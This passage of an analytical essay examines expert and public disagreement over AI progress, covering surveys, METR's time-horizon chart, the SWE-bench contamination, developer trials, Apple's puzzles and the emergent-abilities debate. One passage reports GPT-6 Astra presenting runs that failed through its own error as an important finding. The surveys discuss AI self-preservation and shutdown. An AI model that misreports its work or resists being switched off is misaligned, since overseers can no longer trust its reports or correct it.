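In a reply beneath the essay, one reader complained that Kagan-Kans had quoted accurate criticisms and then described the critics as plugging their ears. Another, a historian, said that scholars in the humanities worry less about whether chatbots work than about students who use them before learning to do the work themselves. The historian had often heard colleagues say that ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but thought this was "just cope". On this account, some academics dismiss what AI can do because they are worried by how much of their students' work it can do.

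Kagan-Kans makes exceptions for politicians such as Bernie Sanders and for general-interest outlets such as The New Yorker. He chose favourable quotations from conservative magazines and dismissive ones from the left, and another writer could choose differently. Even a fair sample of magazines would be evidence about their writers, not about voters. Annenberg's figures give little sign that Democratic voters think AI is useless. They were as likely as Republicans to expect it to help medical research, and about a third of each party had used it many times or almost daily in the past month.

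### Why experts disagree

If optimists have moved to industry, experts in industry should expect more from AI than experts in universities do. The survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) allows a rough check. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who took part, about two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

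Field asked respondents how far they agreed that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only 27% agreed. Average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 was 2.40 among academics, 2.29 among people in industry and 3.57 among safety researchers. The industry group was no more optimistic than the academics, but it had only about 18 members, and engineers in industry generally may think quite differently from staff at the leading AI companies.

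Field found that answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always turn them off, and others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. But the clusters overlap. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

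The tool group also knew less about AI safety. Field asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

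He concluded that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation probably comes from the safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and chose those jobs because they were worried. Most of these researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. People who find the arguments implausible also have little reason to learn the vocabulary.

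The most worried respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less than the others about practical machine learning. Field attributed this to their concern with future systems rather than present failures. A sceptic could just as easily say that they worry because they don't know enough about how the technology works. Field's data offer weak and roughly equal support for both explanations.

He also randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. They included a piece by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who is worried about the risks, a vivid account of imminent superintelligence by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. None clearly changed people's views. If sceptics mainly lacked information, the readings might have had some effect, as Soares's talk at Harvard seemed to have on newcomers. Field suggests that people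 may have been defensive. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the survey could have detected only a large change.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

The widest gap in these surveys is between an AI company's employees and everyone else. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees mostly the same questions (*The AI expectations gap*, 2026). Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert, whether or not anyone used it for that. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. A Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), notes that the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

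Among AI company staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Staff on average expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by then, while American workers expected 28%.

The comparison slightly overstates the public's optimism. The public could answer "don't know", and the researchers excluded those answers, which made up 12% to 21% of the total depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public sample also came from an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. The gap may be narrowing, though. When the polling firm repeated the survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%.

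Among both AI company staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The two groups seem to agree on how automation affects jobs but start from different estimates of how much work AI will do. Sacher and colleagues put people's answers into an economic model, which implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030 based on the median employee's answers and by 5.4% based on the median adult's. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that difference.

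Those beliefs partly reflect experience. Of the Americans who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The two groups may therefore agree only in general terms about what AI can do now, such as that it can write good code, because only Anthropic's staff have watched it do so all day.

The staff may have learned something from working with the technology every day that the public will learn later. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are also more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and employees with shares in the company gain if investors agree with them. All three explanations would produce the same gap, and the survey can't show how much each contributes.

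People who work closely with AI don't always give high estimates of how much it helps them. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had raised the value of their work, its own staff, whose job is to measure advanced AI rather than build or sell it, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI was helping them.

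Experts and the public also disagree about whether AI is good. The summary of Robert Wiblin's September 2025 interview with Pew's Eileen Yam describes a "night and day" difference between a wary public and deeply optimistic AI insiders. The public's fears included that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable, which isn't much of a reason to think it is weak.

### Why a gap in a poll is not a difference in reading

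A poll records what people believe, but not what evidence they saw or how they interpreted it. Field came closest to giving opposed groups the same material, but his readings were arguments and a news story, not test results. He also had too few participants to compare how sceptics and worried experts responded.

Even surveys that question the same people twice have this limitation. Annenberg questioned 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys. Between the two, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. Annenberg did not record whether respondents had been reading about electricity bills, water use or a proposed site near them.

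In the Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, which looks like polarization. Both groups had lived through the same year of new models, but they had probably read different accounts of it and heard different politicians talk about it. Like the students in the 1979 death-penalty experiment, they were also reporting their own change of mind, and people are not very good at judging how their views have changed.

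## Disputes over benchmarks and productivity studies

People arguing about a single published result are looking at the same numbers, which people answering a poll rarely are. That makes it easier to find the assumption they disagree on, and later evidence sometimes shows whose assumption was better.

### How METR draws its chart

METR's time-horizon chart has been interpreted in more conflicting ways than most AI results. Kevin Roose wrote in the New York Times that techno-optimists had seized on it to claim that machines will soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do, while people worried about AI safety had used it as "evidence that the apocalypse is nigh".

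The first version, from March 2025, used 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from single steps that take a few seconds to projects that take many hours. METR paid skilled people to attempt them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. In simplified form, the curve is:

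chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. METR plots h against each model's release date on a logarithmic scale, so a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It doubled between ten and eleven times in six years, or roughly once every seven months.

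When METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but recent models had improved faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the revision, put the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and took this to suggest that human-level AI might be about three years away.

A model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, but some enthusiasts read the trend line as a forecast of reliable work. Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in January 2026 that AI agents should work "reliably" by 2028 on tasks that take an expert a day, and by 2034 on tasks that take a year. The METR author who listed the chart's limitations pointed out that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate. The author also noted that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision, and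 put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

The worried forecasters expect the doublings to speed up, but the METR author warned that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to the size of that speedup. Changing that one number can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for estimating it. Two people can therefore accept all the data on the chart and still disagree by two decades.

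Single points on the chart are also hard to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecast had been much too conservative, even though the plausible range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, METR's highest estimate for a public model was 27 hours. That estimate used a harder set of tasks, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast now looks better than she thought in March.

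### Witkin's case for learning nothing from it

Witkin argued in *Against the METR graph* that the chart "cannot be saved". When a reader objected that it must be worth something, he replied in the comments at Transformer that "the proper update is zero", meaning that the chart shouldn't change readers' beliefs. He allowed that it could persuade someone who doubted that AI was improving at software engineering at all, but he didn't think any such people were left.

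Some of his objections are that a computer can score all of the tasks, a single mistake is costly in only a few, and none involves dealing with anyone else. METR had rated its longer tasks for "messiness", or how much they resemble difficult real work, and no model passed more than 30% of the messier half. METR also acknowledges that about a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied most of the chart's data have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training.

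His other objections concern the human completion times. METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of the tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people its staff knew. It paid them by the hour, so slower work earned more, although they could also win bonuses for speed. On some problems from METR's own code, its engineers finished 5 to 18 times faster than the paid testers.

That last figure casts serious doubt on the individual horizons, but less on the trend. A five-hour horizon might mean an hour's work, or less, for someone who knows the code. If the testers had been too slow by the same factor on every task, the whole line would move down and keep its slope. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven, because a specialist can hardly do a ten-second task any faster but may finish a long one in a fraction of the time. He is right that this would flatten the line. Suppose METR's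 two-second figure for GPT-2 is correct and its 50-minute figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 18 times too long. The horizon would then have grown from two seconds to just under three minutes in six years, which is still a doubling about every 11 months. If the 50-minute figure is only five times too long, the doubling time is about nine months.

Others have since tested parts of his argument. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the chart with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger testers, which could change the doubling time.

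Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although the two steps look equal on the chart. Models had passed the easier range by March 2025, so it can't explain the rapid growth since then. METR has also found mistakes in its own work. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

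On this evidence, Witkin is right about the individual horizons, but "zero" is too strong for the rate of progress on software tasks. His complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer, because reanalyzing the same tasks can't make them more like ordinary work. METR did find that success rose at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of its tasks, which is some evidence against this complaint, but even the messier tasks were fairly tidy.

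Readers have used Witkin's essay to support more than it can. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, published in May, Schubert (2026) argued that sceptics who used to ask for solid trends instead of speculation now have one. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter, cited Witkin and a critique by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, then treated METR's chart as "debunked". Another commenter pointed to other groups that had found a doubling time of about four months. Bouchard asked how a study that applied METR's method could answer criticisms of that method. The reply was that the study had used different tasks and people. That does answer Witkin's complaints about METR's testers and leaked solutions, but not his complaint about realism. Bouchard's better argument was that a trend can't show whether it will continue unless someone can explain what causes it.

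### A benchmark that had leaked

Enthusiasts often take the suspicion of contamination too lightly. It has proved correct for a more widely quoted test, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that a set of hidden tests passes. OpenAI released this version in 2024 after human reviewers had removed faulty problems, and for more than a year companies cited their scores on it when announcing new models. But the projects are public, so the problems and the human solutions were on the internet for any model to learn from.

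In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. It found that for some tasks, leading models, including its own, could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem. It also audited a group of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a review by the research group Epoch AI, gives the same two reasons.

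Of these faults, leaked answers raised scores and bad tests lowered them. Sceptics who said the scores partly reflected memorised answers were right, as were enthusiasts who blamed some of the failures on the tests. Neither side could have known how far off the scores were without examining individual problems, as OpenAI eventually did.

The case also helps to judge Reader B's 80% confidence that a test had leaked. That figure now looks reasonable for a benchmark that has been public for years, but it would need other support for a test written last month and kept private. METR's chart includes both older tasks, whose solutions may have leaked, and later tasks that METR wrote and kept off the internet. Leaks may have inflated scores on the older tasks, perhaps more for newer models, which would make the line too steep. They can't explain success on the later tasks.

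### The trial that found developers slower

In July 2025 METR published a result that suited the sceptics much better. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues, reports an experiment with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 tasks that needed doing, averaging about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

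Before the study, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. AI actually made them take 19% longer, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

Sceptics took the trial as a sign that the benefits of AI coding were partly imaginary. Enthusiasts answered that the programmers were new to Cursor, that the models were already out of date, and that people who know a large project well have the least to gain from help. Hardly anyone disputed that the 16 programmers had been slower with AI, but the two sides disagreed about how far the result applies to other programmers and tools.

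The same organisation had produced both the chart and the trial, so how commentators treated the two is a rough test of their consistency. Marcus and Davis had called it "misguided" to use the chart to predict future AI's abilities, while Marcus wrote favourably about the trial. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the chart seriously, accepted the trial's design too, but suggested that mature projects and unfamiliar tools had made it close to a worst case for AI.

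Neither position is inconsistent in itself. The trial used real jobs and compared the same people with and without AI, so it avoids the two main complaints about the chart. Both studies paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, but this distorts the trial less. Its programmers had the same incentive with and without AI, so most of the effect cancels out, whereas in the chart any slowness inflates the human times. However, anyone who dismisses the chart because about three people attempted each task should also be wary of a trial with 16 programmers. Enthusiasts who object that those programmers knew their code unusually well should likewise consider that the chart's testers were unusually unfamiliar with theirs.

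The difference in speed between people new to a codebase and its maintainers largely reconciles the two results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50-minute horizon means that the model could complete, half the time and on its own, tasks that take newcomers 50 minutes. If maintainers are 5 to 18 times faster, those tasks would take them between 3 and 10 minutes. The jobs in the trial took maintainers about two hours. The chart, read with METR's own figures for its engineers, gave no reason to expect the model to do such jobs unaided.

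METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range: 38% less to 9% more), while new recruits took an estimated 4% less (range: 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had left some tasks out of the trial that they didn't want to do without AI. People leave out the tasks where AI helps them most, so the trial clearly underestimated the time saved. By then the tools had become useful enough to bias the results, and METR decided to change the trial's design. METR (2026) described other methods in its progress report that month, such as using software to analyse the transcripts of coding agents.

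The 19% figure is still a fair result for early 2025, but it is misleading when quoted about the tools of late 2026. The finding that programmers misjudged their own speed may stay relevant longer, because people in every camp still cite what users say AI does for them.

Readers have to take even more on trust with METR's later estimate that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the estimated speed-up "seems like what has been obviously happening", though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. He had looked hard for reasons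 why 16 programmers might be unrepresentative, and a report whose best evidence is mostly redacted calls for at least as much care. Naam, who doubts the fast forecasts, called the redactions irresponsible.

### Apple's puzzles

A month before the first METR trial, researchers at Apple gave sceptics an even more popular result. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs needs at least 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 and ten need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The other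 two puzzles involve swapping the positions of coloured checkers and restacking blocks.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, these models also began to write out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

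Marcus asked in a headline whether Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* was a knockout blow for language models. Others thought that Apple had mostly measured how long a model can write without making a mistake. The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author. It objected that writing out the longest solutions would exceed the models' output limits. It also pointed out that Apple had marked models down for failing to solve versions of River Crossing that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. After many people had shared the reply as a refutation, Lawsen explained that it had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

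The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, but it doesn't explain all of the models' failures. One model also failed the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 moves. Output limits are only a partial explanation too, since accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at around eight to ten discs, before the models reached those limits.

A simpler explanation is that longer solutions give more chances for a mistake. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake spoils the answer. It will solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve, even though its accuracy on each move stays the same. A sudden fall to zero is therefore poor evidence of a sudden loss of reasoning, though this can't explain why the models wrote less working on harder puzzles, or why one failed at 11 moves.

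Lawsen's paper also reported that models could write a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The two sides disagree about whether this counts as reasoning. To an enthusiast, writing the program shows that the model understands the puzzle, while listing all 32,767 moves would show only that it can carry out a long, repetitive task. A sceptic can answer that the program appears in many textbooks, so the model may be remembering it, and that a system that understood a procedure ought to be able to follow it.

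In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the puzzles and found some support for each side. Models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when asked to solve it in small stages so that output limits no longer mattered. But when the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs.

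Newer systems have gone well beyond those limits. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues gave models a plan and the facts they needed, and asked them only to carry out a long series of simple steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed more than a thousand in one go. Two months later, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson, Giuseppe Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used a small, cheap model, gave it the strategy, asked for one move at a time and had several copies vote on each one.

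The success of the million-move system supports the view that the models' main weakness was carrying out long procedures. It also supports the sceptics' practical advice, because the system worked only with outside checks at every step. The stronger claim that such models can't really reason has become hard to defend since AI began helping to prove major theorems.

### Rapid gains and no passes

On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that none of the six leading models it tested met the standard it sets for its own employees on any of the tasks. Three days later, METR reported that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, so each camp had a headline that supported its view.

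Epoch AI's project began with a post by one of its researchers, Anson Ho, who proposed testing AI on real tasks from his job and repeating the tests as models improved. The models failed all of the tasks. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from across the organisation, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements a human employee would have to meet.

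Automatic scoring might miss some of the failures. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put so much information in it that it was hard to read.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% in the November round, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in under a month and OpenAI's gained none.

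For METR, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons doubling about every 3.6 months and reaching 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. The two results are compatible because they use different standards for success. METR's figure allows a model to fail half the time, while Epoch counted a task as passed only if the work was good enough to use without revision, a much harder standard to meet. Under Epoch's standard, a model can improve a great deal and still pass very few tasks. For example, if a task has ten requirements that a model meets independently of one another, meeting 65% of them on average gives it about a 1% chance of meeting all ten, and meeting 82% gives it about a 14% chance.

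Epoch's headline result also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Hong and her colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, a score of zero passes is partly a result of that selection. METR's choice of tasks can mislead in a similar way, since it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Sceptics who object to METR's selection and enthusiasts who object to Epoch's should apply the same objection to both.

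The camps disagree mainly over how quickly progress on checkable tasks spreads to work that needs judgment. Companies can train a model on millions of problems when a computer can mark the answers, and Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in two such fields, programming and mathematics. METR's update is consistent with Epoch's finding. Newsroom America reports that the models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

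Naam tried to measure the gap with figures on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. By his calculation, an extrapolation of METR's chart implied that the best models in September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes that OpenAI's data supported. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation rather than the chart, since METR itself later gave the best public models 27 hours at 50% success, a lower bar. The result also depends heavily on the success rate required. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so the same company's data give a horizon of minutes at 80% success and roughly two hours at 50%.

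## The dispute over emergent abilities

When Apple's researchers made their puzzles longer, the models' scores suddenly fell to zero. Other researchers had already reported scores that suddenly rose as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On their charts, scores stay flat at the level of guessing, then climb steeply.

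OpenAI's GPT-3 began to succeed at a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA did so at 68 billion. Wei and his colleagues claimed that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the trend from smaller models, and that larger models might bring more of them. They didn't claim that an ability requires a fixed size, since better training data might produce it in a smaller model.

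Their best historical example is a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design but about three times as many parameters, later scored above chance.

People worried about AI risk saw a warning in such cases, because a dangerous ability might arrive in the same way. In March 2023 an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments referred to "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Even a writer who had argued against the idea that AI will suddenly become generally intelligent called the paper strong evidence of surprising jumps, in a post on the forum LessWrong that shared the paper's title, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

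### One model, two curves

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), offered another explanation. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose an answer needs L correct tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

chance of a fully correct answer = p^L

average number of wrong tokens = L × (1 − p)

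For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different pictures of the same model:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number right out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Going from five correct tokens to eight raises the exact-match score, which counts only perfect answers, by 11 percentage points, while going from eight to 9.9 raises it by 79. A small test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.5, a model would score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten, so it would seem to lack the ability.

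Real tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge, but GPT-3 behaved roughly as the formula implies. Its exact-match scores on multiplication and addition problems jumped as model size increased, but its performance improved smoothly when the researchers counted wrong tokens in the same answers. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by requiring several correct answers in a row.

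Published scores show the same effect. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) quotes three-digit addition scores of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently of the others, those scores imply single-digit accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The gain per doubling in model size increases for the exact-match score but not for the single-digit score.

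Schaeffer and his co-authors also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench used those measures, because any pattern will appear more often under measures that are used more often.

All-or-nothing scoring also helps to explain the collapse on Apple's puzzles, so a reader who uses it to explain away either the jump or the collapse should accept it for the other too.

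### What readers made of the 2023 paper

Some readers thought the paper had ruled out surprising abilities altogether. On 8 May 2023 *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported Schaeffer as saying that people could perhaps "put that particular concern about AI to bed". The article concluded that nobody need worry about stumbling on artificial general intelligence by accident. Schaeffer told the institute that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". His published paper makes a narrower claim, that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and says that nothing in it should be read as claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

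The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng went further in a 2024 letter to readers, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. He compared emergent abilities to a combination lock with ten digits. The chance of getting all ten right appears to jump, even though the number of correct digits rises gradually. He inferred that abilities such as deception will also grow gradually, leaving plenty of time to spot problems, and that "science-fiction fears of AI-initiated doomsday will remain science fiction".

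Ng's example doesn't support that conclusion. Someone guarding what is behind the lock cares whether it opens, and by the figures above, the lock's chance of opening rises from 11% to 90% while the average number of correct digits rises by less than two. The gradual measure gives a warning only if someone is tracking it and knows how it relates to the harm.

Jason Wei came closest to dismissing the 2023 paper as a technicality. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post from the same year, he wrote that smooth progress on another measure doesn't rebut "the significance of emergence", because many tasks call for a fully correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and a close answer like 37 is of little use. He also pointed to a test of converting phonetic spelling into ordinary spelling, where performance had a large kink even on a smooth measure.

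Wei granted that a smooth measure would matter a great deal if it could predict the abrupt one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) explains why such prediction may be hard. A long chain of reasoning succeeds only if every step does, and people often can't break a task into its steps until they have solved it, so they don't know beforehand which smaller skills to measure.

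The disagreement continued in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, published on 13 February 2024. Koyejo said that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Alex Tamkin of Anthropic answered, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." The strong reading was still in circulation two years later. In its slides *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, dated 5 March 2026, the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford asked of emergent abilities "Is this real?" and gave the 2023 paper's answer as "no". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of research on how networks work internally, takes the opposite view and treats abrupt changes in performance as a fact that undermines safety forecasts.

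The two papers disagreed less than many of their readers did. Wei's 2022 paper had already warned that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual gains, and the 2023 paper conceded that the best measure arguably depends on what people want. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo established that scoring had produced some of the best-known jumps, but not that it had produced all of them. They also reanalysed existing models, so they didn't show that anyone could forecast the next model's abilities.

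### Where the disagreement is about a word

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps on an all-or-nothing measure but rises smoothly on a finer one. The answer depends on what "emergent" means, so no experiment can settle it, and researchers use the word in at least five ways.

To call an ability emergent, Wei and his colleagues required only that large models have it and small ones lack it, while the 2023 paper was about sharp and unpredictable changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replaced size with loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, so that an ability is emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer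 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes another sense, in which an ability is emergent if nobody designed it in, as is the case for everything a neural network learns to do.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argue that all of this has little to do with emergence as scientists who study complex systems understand it. In their field, a property is emergent when scientists can predict a system's behaviour from a simpler description of the whole, without tracking its parts. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without following each molecule. "There is no requirement for discontinuity", they write. A sudden change isn't enough either, so a computer program that does nothing useful until someone writes its last piece isn't an example of emergence.

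On this view, test scores can't establish emergence, and researchers must look inside the network for a simpler mechanism behind the ability. A model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello is one candidate, because it seemed to form an internal picture of the board. Another study found something closer to a "bag of heuristics", so Krakauer and his colleagues regard the case as open.

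The ten-token example shows how far these definitions diverge:

| What makes an ability emergent | Is the ability to get all ten tokens right emergent? |
|---|---|
| Small models lack it and large ones have it | Yes, if only perfect answers count |
| It appears sharply and unpredictably as models grow | No |
| Models with higher loss lack it and those with lower loss have it | Yes, if only perfect answers count |
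| Nobody designed it in | Yes |
| A simpler internal mechanism produces it | Scores can't show this |

People who disagree about whether an ability is emergent may agree about everything the model does. Nor can the risk be judged from the choice of definition. Someone can accept Krakauer's definition of emergence and still expect a model to acquire a dangerous skill without warning, because that fear is about whether people can predict the skill.

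### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Researchers can test whether an ability still appears abruptly when they measure it as finely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends replacing exact match with a continuous score, varying how the question is asked, and looking for changes inside the network that come before the visible jump.

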